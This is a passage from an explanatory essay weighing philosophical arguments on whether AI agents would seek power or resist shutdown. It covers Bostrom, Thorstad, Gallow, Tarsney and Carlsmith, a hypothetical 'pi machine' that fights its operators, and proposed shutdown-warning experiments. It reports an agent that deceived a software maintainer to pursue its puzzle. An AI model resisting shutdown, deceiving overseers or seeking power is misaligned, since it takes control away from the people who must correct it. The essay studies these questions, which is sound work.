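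The reply is surely correct, for the same reason that a system gains nothing from keeping both B and C open if it always values them equally. A paperclip-maker would have no preference among the parts of Dreamland, because none of them contains paperclips. So the count alone can't show that agents will avoid shutdown. Bostrom's simpler argument still holds, because it starts from a system whose goal needs future work, which shutdown would prevent. That argument requires some knowledge of the goal, though very little.

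Thorstad's best objection is that counting the possible rearrangements of an agent's values doesn't show which values the agent is likely to have. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and he gives these outcomes values of 1 and −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber. If we add blackmail and murder to the list, three quarters of the possible rearrangements give the highest value to a crime. But it isn't luck that he didn't become a criminal, and thinking of more crimes doesn't make him more likely to commit one, because he didn't get his values at random. An AI won't get its values from training at random either.

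This seems decisive against using the theorem to estimate how many trained systems will be dangerous, but it doesn't show that training will produce good values. Counting rearrangements would not have predicted what the CoinRun agent learned to pursue. Researchers have to find out what a system values by studying how it was made and what it does.

Thorstad draws on work by another philosopher, J. Dmitri Gallow, who found that superintelligent agents might tend to preserve options but doubts that this would lead them to disempower people. Removing people could close off options, for example by leaving an agent with fewer others to interact with. That might deter an agent whose plans needed willing partners, but it would do little to deter the pi machine, whose task depends more on electricity than on interacting with others.

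Tarsney wrote partly in response to Gallow and to an earlier version of Thorstad's paper. He accepts that the existing theorems rest on narrow assumptions, and he defends only the claim that power is a convergent goal. He acknowledges that he hasn't shown that real AIs will have anything like random goals, or that any power they gained would be bad for us. But he adds that a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be "more than enough to worry about".

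That remark points to a weakness in Thorstad's case. He asks for proof that a *wide range* of agents would probably seek catastrophic power, but the version of the risk argument he takes from Carlsmith requires only that *some* misaligned systems seek power over people and that the problem then grows until humanity has lost control. If a single system could get far enough ahead of everyone else, the behavior of most agents might matter very little. Anyone who argues this way still has to explain why that system would seek so much power and how it would get it.

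### From a reason to a danger

Sienicki and Sienicki agree that an AI could resist people without malevolence, since continued operation or extra resources may help it achieve its objective. But they argue that anyone who calls a particular system dangerous needs evidence about that system's policy (how it chooses what to do), capabilities, opportunities and safeguards.

The policy comes first because a theoretical reason to act may play no part in what a trained network does. Rewarding a system for some result in training doesn't necessarily make it try to maximise that reward. Even if it does pursue an objective, its beliefs about the world may be wrong. The pi machine might overestimate its chance of beating its operators and start a fight it should have avoided, or fail to notice that it could easily win. And a system that would prefer to keep running can't resist shutdown unless it can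 do something that could affect the switch.

Whether the system prefers to keep running also depends on its situation. Sienicki and Sienicki note that the task may be finished, that another system may be ready to take over, or that the objective may favour stopping when an authorised person asks. The value of extra resources depends on the situation too. If acquiring them leaves every existing option as good as before, they can't make the best available plan worse. But a machine that spends a month acquiring computers loses a month of work on its task, and its purchases may alert someone.

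Researchers can investigate much of this by changing one condition at a time. They could give the pi machine a simulated warning of shutdown, and in some runs tell it that an identical machine would continue the calculation. A machine that resisted only to get more digits should not resist in those runs. If it resisted anyway, it might value its own survival, or it might not believe the message. If it did not resist, the researchers could vary how likely resistance was to succeed, to see whether it had no motive to interfere or expected to fail.

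The incident with the software maintainer shows why all four kinds of evidence matter. The agent was willing and able to deceive him for the sake of its puzzle, the test conditions gave it the opportunity, and his alertness was the safeguard that stopped it. The incident is weak evidence about whether the same system would try to gain lasting control over people, because its puzzle gave it no obvious reason to.
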